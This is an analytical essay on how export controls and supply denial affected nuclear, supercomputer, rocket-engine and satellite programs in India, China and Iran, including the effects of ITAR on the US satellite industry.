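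The change in which countries started nuclear weapons programs is good evidence for Miller's argument. Nearly a dozen countries began programs between 1960 and 1980, and only a couple have done so since, according to Brown University's *Nicholas Miller*. Miller, quoted in The Dish's *Our War Against Nuclear War* (2014), notes that the earlier group included American friends and allies such as South Korea, Taiwan, Pakistan, Israel and France. The more recent cases were Iran, North Korea, Iraq and Libya. If American protection alone had been enough to dissuade allies, fewer of them should have started programs before the late 1970s.

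The threat of sanctions can also stop an existing nuclear program if a dependent government did not expect sanctions when the program began. *Hegemony and nuclear proliferation*, Miller's doctoral thesis, uses Taiwan and Pakistan to study when this happens. South Korea similarly cancelled its planned purchase of a plutonium-separation plant from France in January 1976, after the United States unexpectedly threatened to withhold nuclear cooperation and reconsider the two countries' wider security relationship.

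Julia Macdonald, another reviewer, objects that the Nuclear Suppliers Group began at about the same time as the sanctions policy, which makes their effects hard to separate. In the South Korean case, the two worked together, as American officials pressured the buyer while trying to persuade the seller.

Coercion can also backfire. *Nuclear (De)Proliferation* (Petrovics, 2018) analyzed more than 8,000 observations, each covering one country in one year, from 1945 to 2012. It found that the most common coercive tactics did more to encourage proliferation than to reverse it, and that the outcome depended most on how a policy affected the target's sense of security. *The Right Tool* (Petrovics, 2021) adds that studies which record only success or failure miss dangerous reactions. These findings are compatible with Miller's, since a threat may deter a dependent government that has not yet started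 a weapons program, while punishment may convince an isolated one that it needs a bomb.

### What the controls did alone, and what they did with diplomacy

Supply controls alone have a poor record against determined governments. South Africa secretly built nuclear weapons and later dismantled them, while Pakistan and North Korea still have theirs. North Korea reduced its need for imports by choosing a reactor it could build and fuel largely by itself, apparently using published information about older British reactors.

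The controls raised costs and caused delays, and the Office of Technology Assessment thought their main value was to give other policies time to work. Delay helps because a government that already has a bomb is much harder to persuade. In South Korea, the United States could apply pressure before the country had a plant for making bomb material. In Libya, years of dependence on smugglers gave intelligence agencies time to find the program.

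Jacob (2023), who studied Iraq, Taiwan, Libya and Iran, found that sanctions sometimes helped end weapons programs, either by limiting a government's resources or by changing its reasons for wanting a bomb. Supply controls mainly limit resources, so changing those reasons depends mostly on security guarantees, threats and agreements.

The combination probably reduced strategic danger more clearly than CoCom did. It delayed a capability that could greatly increase the risk of catastrophe, and in several countries the delay became permanent because the government lost interest or gave in to pressure. Both superpowers also supported it. Miller (2024), in *The Future of Nuclear Proliferation after the War in Ukraine*, calculates that a new nuclear power has appeared only about once every seven years, and that none had in the previous 15. He credits American policy and the wider nonproliferation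 system with much of this restraint, but warns that countries are learning to protect their economies from sanctions.

Diplomacy also depends on the target believing that it will gain by stopping. A commentary by Miller for the think tank CNAS (2019) describes how the United States weakened that belief. Iraq dismantled its programs after the Gulf War, but severe sanctions remained, and the United States invaded in 2003. The Agreed Framework froze North Korea's plutonium production for eight years, but during that time Washington repeatedly failed to meet its commitments, and North Korea secretly began enriching uranium. The agreement collapsed in 2002, and North Korea tested a bomb four years later.

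## How India built what it was refused

The Nuclear Suppliers Group wrote its rules because of India, and for the next three decades India went without most foreign nuclear technology. India also failed to get an American supercomputer for research in the late 1980s, and in 1993 it lost a promised transfer of Russian rocket technology. Indian engineers eventually built a substitute in each field. Goswami, an analyst at the Takshashila Institution in Bengaluru, argues from this record that denial can leave its target stronger. He also concedes that becoming independent was a heavy burden for India, though far heavier for some of these technologies than for others.

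### Reactors after the Canadian withdrawal

Canada supplied India's first heavy-water power reactors, which run on natural uranium and so need no enrichment plant. The two governments agreed on a 200-megawatt reactor in Rajasthan in 1963 and a second in 1966. According to CCNR's *Past CANDU Sales* (1996), a history by Canadian critics of nuclear power, Canada's state reactor company also gave India the design information for free.

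On 22 May 1974, four days after India's nuclear test, Canada suspended shipments and technical help, and it formally ended cooperation two years later. Canadian staff left the second Rajasthan reactor unfinished, and it did not start up until 1981. The first reactor had taken nine years from agreement to operation and the second took fifteen, so the withdrawal may have delayed the second by about six years. The first power reactor that India built without a foreign supplier entered service near Madras in January 1984, almost ten years after the suspension.

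By 1995 India had six power reactors of its own, but their design was dated. All were in the 200-megawatt class, while Canada had signed a contract in 1973 to sell Argentina a 600-megawatt reactor. Cooling problems limited the two at Madras to 175 megawatts. Five of the six had pressure tubes made of an alloy that tends to become brittle and that Canada had used only in its early reactors. In 1993 broken turbine blades at the Narora plant started a fire that destroyed the turbine hall and blacked out the station.

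Canada's withdrawal explains only part of India's reactor problems. The first Rajasthan reactor, which Canada finished, cracked so badly that its rating fell to 100 megawatts. A. Gopalakrishnan, the departing head of India's nuclear regulator, said India could fix its reactors and blamed the Department of Atomic Energy for failing to organise the work. But the isolation did lasting harm. The Tribune, an Indian newspaper, reports that shortages of fuel and newer technology held back nuclear power for decades.

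### A substitute for a Cray

In 1984 the United States and Japan, the main makers of supercomputers, agreed on guidelines for exporting them. Johnston (1998) explains in *U.S. Export Control Policy in the High Performance Computer Sector* that the controls worked at first because a buyer could hardly hide a supercomputer. Manufacturers made few of them, and the machines were very large and needed constant help from the maker.

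The American company Cray supplied a supercomputer to India's weather service but not to the Indian Institute of Science in Bangalore. Accounts of the refusal differ. *Giga hit or mega flop?* (Down To Earth, 1998) dates it to about 1988. *Cray Deal a Casualty of Atomic Weapon Fears* (Auerbach, 1993), a newspaper report, describes a $10 million computer that Cray built for the institute around 1990. American officials argued for two years about how to keep it out of weapons work, and India gave up on the deal in December 1992. Goswami dates the restrictions to India's 1998 nuclear tests, about ten years too late.

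India had already started looking for an alternative. In November 1987 the government created the Centre for Development of Advanced Computing, or C-DAC, which developed the PARAM supercomputers. Its engineers linked up to 256 small, widely available computers to work on parts of a problem at the same time, rather than copying the Cray. They had a prototype by 1990, within three years and for about $10 million, the price of the one Cray.

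Auerbach reports that by 1993 the latest PARAM was 28 times as powerful as the Cray India had ordered, and that a PARAM cost about $350,000. The comparison makes PARAM look better than it was, because the Cray used 11-year-old technology and a parallel machine approaches full speed only on problems that divide neatly into parts. The best Crays were still far more powerful. India Environment Portal's *Fray over Cray* reports that C-DAC nevertheless sold 30 machines in its first few years, four abroad.

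India lost little time to the computer export controls, partly through luck, because cheap processors were making them obsolete everywhere. By 1993 American workstations were fast enough to need supercomputer licences, and the Clinton administration raised the threshold tenfold.

PARAM also depended on foreign parts. Later models used processors from the American companies Sun and IBM, according to Computerworld's *India agency offers build-to-order supercomputer*, and a foreign factory made the communications chip that C-DAC designed. India had learned to build supercomputers without learning to make their processors. That approach is much harder for China now that American controls cover the chips themselves.

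### Twenty years for a rocket engine

A cryogenic engine burns liquid hydrogen with liquid oxygen, which must be kept below −253 °C and −183 °C respectively. It gets more thrust from each kilogram of propellant than other chemical engines do. ISRO, the Indian space agency, wanted one for the GSLV, a rocket that would carry communications satellites of about two tonnes towards an orbit 36,000 kilometres up. The agency expected to need about 15 years to develop the engine on its own but only six with imported technology, according to the Indian magazine Frontline. In January 1991 it agreed to pay the Soviet agency Glavkosmos 2.35 billion rupees, then about $128 million, for two finished rocket stages and the technology to make more.

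The deal conflicted with the guidelines of the Missile Technology Control Regime, which the United States and six allies had set up in 1987 to limit the spread of missiles that could carry 500 kilograms at least 300 kilometres. The guidelines also cover space rockets, which use much of the same technology. In May 1992 the United States imposed two years of trade sanctions on ISRO and Glavkosmos.

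The Clinton administration then threatened Russia with more sanctions if the sale went ahead and raised the prospect of billions of dollars in contracts if it did not, the Los Angeles Times (1993) reported. Russia agreed to freeze the transfer in July 1993 and officially suspended the contract in October, according to The Week's *The Indo-Soviet cryogenic engine deal and MTCR* (2026). Russia received $400 million of work on the International Space Station and access to the commercial satellite launch market. India received seven finished stages but no help in making its own.

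ISRO began developing its own version of the engine in April 1994. Its chairman had said the previous summer that an Indian engine would be ready to fly in about four years, though his engineers privately expected ten, as The Hindu reported. The first flight, in April 2010, failed when a fuel pump stopped. The engine first flew successfully on 5 January 2014.

S. Ramakrishnan, who had directed ISRO's liquid-propulsion centre, explained the delay in Frontline's *Will be able to repeat the success* (2014). His engineers worked from Russian documents they had obtained before the transfer stopped, so they knew the engine's design but often not the reasons for it. The Russians, who wanted to keep selling finished stages, then stopped answering questions. They would not explain the booster pump, for example, and a booster pump failed in 2010. A partial transfer can leave engineers copying a design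 they do not understand. Pakistan had similar trouble with Khan's stolen centrifuge plans.

The Indian government told parliament in Lok Sabha's *Cryogenic Technology* (2014) that the finished engine was as efficient as foreign engines, and the Indian stage was lighter than the Russian one. The Russian stages had been heavier than promised, and the first GSLV carried a 1.5-tonne satellite instead of the planned 2.5 tonnes. Frontline counts two successes in six flights with Russian stages, while India's state auditor counts four.

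If the import had gone to plan, India would have had the engine in early 1997, 17 years before it did. The Space Review's *GSLV-D5 success* (2014) argues that India should have succeeded two decades earlier, but that would have been only three years after the Soviet contract. The refusal probably delayed India by less than 17 years, because ISRO's schedules were too optimistic anyway. In December 2006 the government expected the first flight within a year, according to the Lok Sabha's *Test on Use of Cryogenic Technology* (2006), but it took more than three. Even with Russian help, Indian companies would have needed time to master unfamiliar materials and manufacturing methods.

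The financial cost is also easy to exaggerate. The Comptroller and Auditor General of India's *Management of Launch Services* (2016) found that India paid 43.7 billion rupees, somewhat under $1 billion, for foreign rockets to launch 12 communications satellites between 2000 and 2015. But ten of them weighed more than 2.5 tonnes, too heavy for the GSLV even if its engine had been ready on time. The clearer loss was a six-to-seven-year delay to three lighter satellites. The auditor blamed the space department for starting work on them before the engine had flown.

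### Did the refusals cause the programs?

Three tests help show whether denial caused a program or only slowed an existing one. If plans existed before the refusal, denial was not the original cause. If funding jumped afterwards, denial probably made the program more urgent. If the program outlasted the controls, that is better evidence of lasting independence than of cause, since a program may survive simply because the country had always wanted it.

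Of India's programmes, supercomputing offers the best evidence that denial led the country to build its own technology. India set up and funded a new organisation, C-DAC, in response to its trouble buying foreign machines. C-DAC survived the return of American competition in the mid-1990s, when its director, V. P. Bhatkar, complained that the United States did not want an Indian supercomputer industry to develop. In 2015 the government began a National Supercomputing Mission, which has installed 37 machines with about half their content from India, according to Goswami.

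The reactors clearly fail the first test, because India ordered the two Madras reactors in 1967 and 1971, before Canada withdrew, and Indian suppliers were already providing more than half the content of the Rajasthan plants. Higher spending after 1974 would prove little, since India had to pay for the Madras reactors anyway. The program did outlast the controls, and India built its own larger, 700-megawatt reactors after foreign suppliers returned.

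The rocket engine also fails the first test, because India had plans for it long before the refusal. An ISRO team began studying cryogenic engines in 1971, but the agency soon closed the project. In the mid-1970s it turned down a French offer to transfer the technology for 10 million rupees. About a decade later France wanted 10 billion. In November 1990 the Indian government approved an Indian-designed engine, two months before ISRO signed the Soviet contract. American pressure on Russia therefore blocked a shortcut that ISRO had preferred to its own design.

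The funding evidence for the engine is suggestive at best. FlightGlobal reported that almost half of India's $330 million space budget for 1995–96 went to the GSLV, but that share covered the whole rocket, and one year's figure cannot show whether funding jumped. The engine program did last, and ISRO later developed a larger cryogenic engine for a heavier rocket. India still wants foreign help where it can get it. In December 2025, Business Today's *Game-changer for ISRO* described a deal for Russia to transfer the technology for a powerful engine that burns kerosene with liquid oxygen, a type ISRO's 1971 team had hoped to build.

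### The bomb and the 2008 agreement

India tested nuclear weapons again despite the denial, exploding five devices in May 1998, and Pakistan responded with its own tests within weeks. The Canadian-supplied research reactor had kept running after 1974, and in 1985 India started a larger one, Dhruva, which could make up to 25 kilograms of plutonium a year, enough for three to five simple bombs. India wanted a bomb mainly because of China's weapons and the rivalry with Pakistan, which export controls did not address.

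In some ways denial left outsiders with less control. Inspectors had no access to the power reactors that India built itself, each of which could have made 50 to 60 kilograms of weapons-grade plutonium a year. Nobody abroad could set conditions on India's own PARAM supercomputers either, whereas the Cray sold to its weather service came with conditions. Those conditions seem to have worked, since Indian newspapers complained in 1992 that engineers working on missiles and a combat aircraft could not use the Cray.

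Gary Milhollin, an American campaigner against nuclear proliferation, thought the refusal was right anyway. He told Auerbach that a country's ability to make a pistol was no reason to sell it an assault rifle. That is a good argument against selling India the best Crays, but a weak one against selling it an old model that PARAM soon overtook.

The rocket engine had little direct military value. According to The Week, no country has fielded a missile with a cryogenic engine. The fuel is so cold that a missile could not stand loaded and ready for long. American officials worried more about related skills, such as joining rocket stages together. The larger benefit of the bargain may have been Russia's promise to follow the missile guidelines, made when its space industry was desperate for money. If that promise prevented even one sale of missile technology to a more reckless buyer, it could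 have done more for international safety than keeping technology from India did.

In 2005 President George W. Bush and Prime Minister Manmohan Singh announced that they would reopen civilian nuclear trade. The Nuclear Suppliers Group exempted India from its ban in September 2008, and the two governments signed their agreement that October. India kept its weapons and stayed outside the Nonproliferation Treaty. In return it agreed to put 14 of its 22 power reactors under international inspection and to continue its voluntary halt to nuclear testing. Canada later resumed nuclear trade too. It agreed to sell India $2.6 billion of uranium 51 years after the 1974 test, according to The Tribune's *India, Canada ink $2.6 bn uranium supply pact*.

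Goswami calls the 2008 agreement an admission of defeat, and it was one if the aim was to keep India from becoming a nuclear power. But the long embargo had also given the suppliers something to trade. In 1976 India had lost Canadian help rather than accept wider inspections, but by 2008 it needed fuel badly enough to open most of its power reactors to inspectors. The agreement also carried risks. Eight reactors stayed closed, and imported uranium for the others left India free to use more of its own for weapons. Other governments could also conclude that a country that held out long enough would eventually win acceptance.

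### Whether denial made India stronger

Goswami's claim best fits supercomputing, where India found a cheaper technology and lost little time. He also credits denial with India's low-cost satellite launches, but the evidence for that is weaker. The commercial launches used an older rocket, the PSLV, whose second-stage engine came from technology that France had willingly shared. About 35 ISRO engineers had helped develop that technology in France. The state auditor also found that six commercial launches did not recover their costs, so some of the low prices were subsidies.

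Indian engineers worked alongside the French engine's designers, learned to make it themselves and put it in their most reliable rocket. If Russia had likewise completed the transfer of its cryogenic engine, India would probably have gained much the same independence in that technology, years sooner than it did.

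## How US satellite export rules led foreign makers to drop American parts

India built substitutes for technology that other countries refused to sell it. When the United States tightened its satellite export rules in 1999 to keep technology from China, many of the customers who looked for substitutes for American parts were in allied countries. Once a European company removed the controlled American parts from its satellites, it could sell the satellites to China or launch them on Chinese rockets without US permission.

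### Three failed launches and a new law

In 1988 President Reagan agreed to let China launch American-made communications satellites. Chinese rockets were cheap, but three of them exploded with American satellites on board, in 1992, 1995 and 1996. The third rocket carried Intelsat 708, a satellite built by the American company Loral. The rocket tipped over at lift-off in February 1996 and hit a hillside 22 seconds later. China reported six deaths, while other estimates put the toll at about 100.

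Insurers would not cover more launches until outside experts had reviewed China's investigation. A Loral executive led the review, with engineers from Loral, its American rival Hughes and European companies. Chinese investigators had blamed a broken wire in one part of the guidance system. The reviewers pointed out two other places where the fault might be. In May 1996 they sent China their report without an export licence. Chinese engineers ran the tests the reviewers recommended and found the fault in one of those two places.

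Hughes had given similar help after the 1995 failure. According to *China*, the Congressional Research Service's chronology of the affair, the company showed Chinese engineers serious flaws in how they calculated the forces on a rocket's nose cone. One Commerce Department official had approved the release of Hughes's report without consulting the State or Defense Departments.

In April 1998 the *New York Times* reported that prosecutors were investigating both companies. Two years earlier, President Clinton had moved commercial satellites from the State Department, which licenses arms exports, to the Commerce Department, which licenses dual-use goods. Critics blamed this change for the leaks. In autumn 1998 Congress passed an act that returned all satellites and their parts to the State Department's munitions list, which put them under the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR)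 from 15 March 1999. The law firm Milbank notes that the act also took away the president's power to decide which list satellites belonged on.

The press reports and hearings of 1998, along with domestic politics, had more to do with the law than the Cox report did. The House committee under Representative Christopher Cox approved its classified report on 30 December 1998, after the law had passed, and published a declassified version only in May 1999. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Defense Industrial Base Assessment* (2007) nevertheless describes the change as a result of the report. As Lamb's *Satellites, Security, and Scandal* (2005) explains, supporters put the measure in a package with dozens of unrelated amendments, and impeachment left Clinton too weak to fight it. The Cox report also accused China of stealing nuclear weapons secrets, an allegation that helped end exchanges between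 American and Chinese weapons laboratories.

American agencies disagreed about how much the companies had helped China. A classified Pentagon study in 1997 reportedly found the companies had significantly improved the guidance of Chinese nuclear missiles, while CIA analysts saw no proliferation concern. A joint review in 1998 concluded the companies' advice might have helped China find the 1996 fault sooner and could make its rockets more reliable. Lamb argues that the advice did not improve the rockets' accuracy or range, and that European engineers could have given much the same advice. Loral settled for $20 million. Hughes and Boeing, which had bought Hughes's satellite business, settled for $32 million.

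### How one part brings a satellite under American rules

An ITAR-controlled part stays under American control after a foreign company builds it into something else. European governments had defied a similar American claim in the 1982 pipeline dispute. Suppose a French company puts one controlled American chip in a $300 million communications satellite. It then needs American permission to sell the satellite abroad or ship it to a foreign launch site, and it will not get permission for a launch in China. Because a single controlled part brings the whole satellite under the rules, the company has a reason to replace all of them, even the cheap and ordinary ones.

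Customers who had no interest in China also had reasons to avoid American suppliers. An American manufacturer needed approval to discuss technical details with a foreign buyer, talk to insurers in London or help ground controllers fly the satellite, according to The Space Review's *The effects of export control on the space industry*. The State Department refused fewer than 1 percent of applications between 2003 and 2006, but it took more than three months on average to process agreements to provide technical help. CSIS's *Preserving America's Strength in Satellite Technology* (2002) describes a European satellite builder that wanted $50 million of electronic modules. The American supplier was still waiting for a licence to bid, so the builder bought from European and Japanese companies.

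European governments encouraged manufacturers to drop American parts. The European Space Agency paid to develop some competing products. After the agency studied the effects of ITAR, engineers redesigned a European star tracker, an instrument that works out which way a satellite is pointing, to use French components instead of American ones.

### Alcatel's satellites for Chinese rockets

In the early 2000s the French company Alcatel began offering an "ITAR-free" satellite, which appealed to customers mainly because they could launch it from China. From 1999 to early 2006 no Chinese operator bought a satellite subject to the American rules, while European and Israeli companies won at least six orders. In April 2005 a Chinese rocket launched the first of Alcatel's ITAR-free satellites.

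The Space Review credits the American rules with helping Alcatel double its market share, from about 10 percent in 1998 to over 20 percent in 2004. But all of that growth came before the first ITAR-free satellite flew, so any contribution from such satellites must have come from orders rather than deliveries.

Satellites sold as "ITAR-free" could still contain American components that the component makers had classed as dual-use, sometimes wrongly. Between 2001 and 2003 Aeroflex, an electronics company in New York, shipped 100 custom chips to France for the Spacebus 4000, the model that Alcatel's successor, Thales Alenia Space, sold as ITAR-free. SpaceNews reports that the chips were later launched into orbit from China, and that the State Department said they had given China more reliable satellites. Aeroflex agreed to an $8 million fine in 2013. According to the State Department, the company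 had disclosed nearly all the violations itself.

Thales had long complained that the State Department was adding harmless parts to the munitions list to block sales to China. In August 2013 the company accepted that American suppliers had instead been mislabelling parts since about 2000, SpaceNews reported. By then Thales had abandoned its ITAR-free satellite line.

### The case that the rules hurt American industry

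Critics of the rules most often cite the American share of world satellite manufacturing revenue, which fell from 63 percent in 1996–98 to 41 percent in 2002–05. The Air Force study covers one more year and adds two measures.

| American share of | Before the rules | 1999–2001 | 2002–06 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite manufacturing revenue | 63% (1996–98) | 52% | 42% |
| All commercial communications satellites launched | 84% (1994–98) | 79% | 65% |
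| Geostationary communications satellites launched | 72% (1994–98) | 66% | 62% |

Geostationary satellites, which are large and expensive and stay above one point on the equator, are the better test of competitiveness, according to the Air Force study. The American share of these fell by 10 percentage points, about half as much as the American share of revenue did. The other two measures started unusually high because American companies were also building dozens of smaller satellites in the late 1990s for the Iridium and Globalstar telephone networks.

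The study also drew on a mandatory survey, in which 202 companies reported losing $2.35 billion of foreign sales to ITAR between 2003 and 2006, mainly because licences took so long. That equalled about 17 percent of their actual foreign sales but only about 1 percent of their total sales, which grew by 44 percent over the same period. An industry association's estimate in SpaceWar's *AIA Welcomes Export Control Review of Space Systems and Components* (2012) is much higher, at $21 billion from 1999 to 2009. Both figures come from an industry that wanted looser rules, and nobody can verify the value of lost sales.

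A larger survey, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *U.S. Space Industry "Deep Dive" Assessment* (2014), put lost sales at between $988 million and $2 billion for 2009–12. Its most useful evidence is companies' accounts of their own decisions. One refused to sell magnets to a Canadian satellite supplier because it could not be sure they were exempt from the controls, although the buyer said they were. Another said that customers in allied countries treated it as "the supplier of last choice". More than 200 respondents said the controls had led foreign companies to avoid American parts or design them out, and 128 said the controls had helped create new foreign competitors.

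Lamb cites as evidence a decline in the American share of the satellite components market from 90 percent in 1995 to 56 percent in 1999. But the rules took effect only in March 1999, so they cannot have caused most of the decline.

### Hoffner's rebuttal

*The Myth of “ITAR-Free”* (Hoffner, 2020) argues that the harm was much smaller than most officials and executives believed. Hoffner points out that studies of market share nearly always stopped by 2008. The American share of manufacturing revenue was close to its old level by 2009, and in 2013 it reached 69 percent, higher than before the rules, even though they were still in force. Hoffner accepts that the share might have been higher without ITAR, but the recovery rules out permanent damage to the industry as a whole.

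He also objects to using 1996–98 as the baseline. Companies record a satellite's revenue in the year it launches, usually at least two or three years after the order, so much of the revenue from those supposedly freer years came from satellites ordered while ITAR still applied. The same delay also weakens the critics' case. By 1999–2001 the American share of revenue had already fallen from 63 to 52 percent, about half of the total decline, yet many of the satellites launched in those years must have been ordered before March 1999.

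Hoffner attributes much of the fall to the collapse of the telecommunications boom. Iridium and Globalstar went bankrupt, and Teledesic cancelled a large constellation. Lamb reports that customers worldwide ordered only four commercial satellites in 2002. American manufacturers had supplied most of the big constellations, so the slump hit them harder than their foreign rivals and reduced the US share.

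Hoffner also argues that almost nobody was selling ITAR-free satellites by the time the rules changed in 2014, and that the most profitable model had contained controlled American parts all along. This shows that such satellites were not then driving American companies out of the market. It is weaker evidence about demand, because Thales gave up its ITAR-free line during a State Department investigation, not for lack of buyers.

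Finally, he argues that foreign competitors would have emerged anyway. Europe and China wanted satellite industries for military and economic reasons, and ITAR had also applied in the 1980s without causing a comparable European effort. That comparison is only suggestive, since European companies had less experience then and the 1999 rules covered more.

Hoffner's case against the market-share figures is convincing, because the timing fits badly, the slump explains part of the fall, and the share recovered without reform. But he does not account for the surveys, in which companies described particular orders they had lost and parts that customers had replaced. The rules did lead foreign makers to drop American components. Compliance burdened small suppliers most, and their losses hardly show in national totals. Removing every controlled part from a satellite was much harder, and the company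 with the best reason to do it sold satellites for a decade without succeeding. The United States therefore kept more leverage than the "ITAR-free" label suggested.

### The 2014 reform

In April 2012 the U.S. Department of Defense (2012) concluded that Commerce Department licensing could manage the risks of exporting less sensitive satellite technology. Congress then restored the president's power to decide which export control list covered satellites, and in 2014 most commercial satellites and their parts returned to Commerce's control. By the end of 2020 American companies had exported almost $9.9 billion of satellites and spacecraft under Commerce rules, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *The Fourth USML to CCL Regulatory Change* (2021).

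The reform kept the ban on China. Kevin Wolf, the Commerce official in charge, said that no American content could go there, not even a minor part inside a foreign product. Operators in Canada or Germany now had less reason to avoid American parts, but a company that wanted to launch from China had as much reason as before. Hoffner thinks the reform was politically possible because it kept the ban, defence budgets were shrinking and the commercial market was growing.

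### Chinese rockets and missiles

China reported 27 consecutive successful launches between October 1996 and the end of 2002. If American advice contributed to this record, China had received it before the new rules and could keep using it. The rules mainly deprived China of customers. It launched no commercial satellites between 2000 and late 2003, but it kept launching its own, and European manufacturers later brought back some of the foreign business.

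China had developed its first space rockets from ballistic missiles, and a CIA comparison of the two found that six of eleven categories of technology were the same and four were similar. Lessons about testing and quality control could therefore have helped the missile program, and the ban may have prevented more of them. But China was already moving to the DF-31, a mobile, solid-fuel missile that differed from the rockets that carried American satellites.

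The Cox committee judged that by 2015 China could have as many as 1,000 warheads on up to 100 intercontinental missiles. By common estimates, its whole stockpile that year was about 260 warheads. Satellite export rules probably don't explain the difference. American intelligence had concluded in 1999 that China could already put several warheads on its existing long-range missile but had not done so, which suggests its leaders chose not to.

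The rules therefore probably did little to delay Chinese missiles, and that small benefit would not outweigh much added hostility. Lamb argues that cooperation also taught American companies about Chinese rockets and could have lowered the risk of war. The first benefit is plausible, but there is little evidence for the second. Cooperation on satellite launches did not stop China from firing missiles into the waters near Taiwan in March 1996, a few weeks after the Intelsat crash.

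### BeiDou and Tiangong

China also built its own versions of systems in which the United States led. The one most clearly linked to the export rules is the DFH-4 communications satellite, which China sold to Nigeria and Venezuela. The Space Review reports that these buyers feared American export policy. But Chinese engineers already hoped before 1999 to export satellites of world standard, so the rules did more to bring them customers than to motivate them.

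The link to export rules is weaker for BeiDou, the satellite navigation system that China would almost certainly have wanted under any export policy. China approved the program in 1994 and launched the first test satellite in 2000, too soon after the 1999 law for the law to have prompted it. Export rules also didn't keep China from using the American GPS system, since anyone could buy a receiver. China worried instead that the United States might switch off or degrade the signal in a war. CSIS noted in 2002 that this risk was encouraging other countries to build their own systems, and Europe, an ally with access to American technology, developed one too.

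China also planned the Tiangong space station well before the Wolf Amendment, the best-known American measure against Chinese spaceflight. In 1992 Chinese leaders approved a human spaceflight program that was to end in a station. The amendment dates from 2011 and bars NASA from working directly with China without special permission. China launched a small test station that September, too soon for the amendment to have influenced it, and finished assembling Tiangong in 2022.

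Prestige alone gave China enough reason to pursue human spaceflight. *China as a Military Space Competitor* (Lewis, 2004) described human spaceflight as mainly a political act with little military benefit. The political scientist James Clay Moltz told the USCC, a commission that advises Congress on China, that Beijing used civil space projects to strengthen its legitimacy at home. A place on the International Space Station might have persuaded China to build a smaller station of its own, or to build it later, but China's exclusion removed the main alternative to building one. That exclusion began long before 2011, when the Wolf Amendment made it harder for NASA to cooperate with a Chinese program that was already too late to prevent.

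## Sanctions and supply denial against Iran's nuclear program

For two decades after Iran's 1979 revolution, the United States relied mainly on persuading other countries not to sell Iran nuclear technology. The UN Security Council began banning such sales in 2006, and from 2010 to 2013 American and European sanctions cut deeply into Iran's oil income. Iran nevertheless increased its centrifuges from about 100 in 2003 to about 19,000 in 2013. In 2015 it agreed to take about two-thirds of them out of use in return for an end to most of the sanctions. Supporters of the sanctions credit them with that agreement, while critics think they mainly gave Iran a reason to build more centrifuges.

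### From the Shah's reactors to enrichment

Iran's nuclear program began in the late 1950s with American help. According to the Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, the Shah received a small research reactor from the United States and later contracted to buy power reactors from West Germany and France. Even then, the United States refused to sell him plutonium separation technology. The revolutionary government at first dismissed the program as expensive and a source of dependence on the West. It changed its mind during the 1980–88 war with Iraq, which used chemical weapons on a large scale. Akbar Hashemi Rafsanjani, who later became president, recalled that Iran's leaders had wanted the option of a bomb in case their enemy used one.

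Iran belongs to the Nonproliferation Treaty, which does not mention enrichment. Most power reactors need uranium enriched to between 3 and 5 percent, while a bomb needs about 90 percent, and the same centrifuges can produce both. Iran has always said it wants only fuel, but many assessments conclude that it worked on a weapon design until late 2003, then stopped that work but kept developing enrichment. This strategy, known as hedging, preserves the option of building a bomb without a decision to build one.

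### Closing off Russia and China

The fullest account of American efforts to cut off Iran's suppliers is *Heading Off Iran's Bomb* (2002) by Einhorn and Samore, who had both worked on the problem in the Clinton administration. In the 1980s the Reagan administration persuaded West European governments not to resume nuclear cooperation with Iran, and West Germany left two reactors at Bushehr half-built. Iran then turned to Russia and China.

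China agreed in 1992 to sell Iran two power reactors but suspended the deal in 1995, partly because of American pressure. The Washington Institute reports that the two sides also disagreed over the design and site, and that Iran could not pay. In 1997 China promised not to begin any new nuclear cooperation with Iran, according to the White House (1997). In return, it gained access to American nuclear technology.

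Russia was harder to persuade. In January 1995 it signed an $800 million contract to complete one reactor at Bushehr. American officials soon discovered a secret protocol in which Russia's atomic energy ministry had also agreed to supply a centrifuge plant. President Clinton protested to President Yeltsin in May, and Yeltsin promised to cancel anything that could help Iran militarily. That December Russia agreed that while construction continued, it would limit its help to the one reactor, its fuel and related training.

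The ministry resented this promise, and in 1998, under a new minister, its institutes began offering Iran sensitive technology again. The United States imposed sanctions on three of the institutes and withheld joint projects that the minister wanted. Moscow stopped some sales, including laser equipment for enriching uranium, but its investigations were often half-hearted. Washington had more success with Russian missile companies, apparently because the largest ones expected to earn more from working with American firms than from Iran.

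Cancelling the centrifuge plant was probably the most valuable result of this pressure. Russian centrifuges were much better than anything Iran could make, and Iranian engineers would have learned from installing them. The campaign against the Bushehr reactor is harder to defend. Russia planned to supply its fuel and take back the used fuel, which contains plutonium, and the United States had just promised North Korea reactors of much the same type. Some Russian officials argued that cooperation let them watch Iran's program and gave them something to withdraw if Iran broke its promises. Miller found that power reactors rarely lead to weapons, which supports their argument.

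Iran had also contacted a covert supplier, the Khan network, in the late 1980s and obtained designs for a simple centrifuge that its own industry could make. By the summer of 1999, Iranian scientists had enriched uranium in a set of 19 centrifuges. The loss of the Russian plant cannot have driven Iran to covert buying, because the first contact came years before Yeltsin's promise. The European refusals of the 1980s may have contributed, although a government that wanted a secret route to a bomb would have had reason to buy secretly anyway.

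A Carnegie Endowment assessment (April 1997) called the American record mixed, with important successes on the nuclear side. In 2002 Einhorn and Samore warned that Iran might soon reach a "point of no return", after which it would no longer need foreign help. That August an Iranian opposition group revealed that Iran was building a large enrichment plant at Natanz.

### Slower and poorer equipment

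After the revelation, Iran suspended enrichment during talks with Britain, France and Germany, then resumed it in early 2006. The Security Council demanded in July 2006 that Iran stop enriching, and in December banned countries from supplying it with goods for enrichment, plutonium separation or heavy-water reactors. Later resolutions restricted more dual-use goods and named more companies and officials whose assets governments had to freeze. The last of them, in June 2010, also banned sales of major weapons to Iran and set up a panel of experts to monitor the sanctions.

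American officials expected the controls on parts and materials to slow the program directly, and the wider economic pressure to change how much Iran's leaders valued it. Assessing these two effects requires different evidence.

Tom Donilon, President Obama's national security adviser, argued that sanctions had directly delayed Iran's nuclear program in a speech published as Brookings' *Iran and International Pressure* (2011). In 2007, the head of Iran's nuclear agency had boasted that Iran would have 50,000 centrifuges within four years. By November 2011 it had installed only 8,000, of which about 6,000 were running. The UN panel had also concluded that sanctions were slowing the program.

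The gap between 50,000 and 8,000 exaggerates what the controls achieved, since the original target was a boast. Donilon partly credited Iranian mistakes, and the Stuxnet computer worm had damaged centrifuges at Natanz. The quality of the machines is better evidence of the controls' effect. Iran kept installing its oldest design for years because it struggled to get materials and components for better ones. American officials also credited the controls with seriously delaying a research reactor that could have produced plutonium. The controls therefore did more to keep Iran's technology poor than to limit the number of simple machines it could build, as Kemp's work on centrifuges would suggest.

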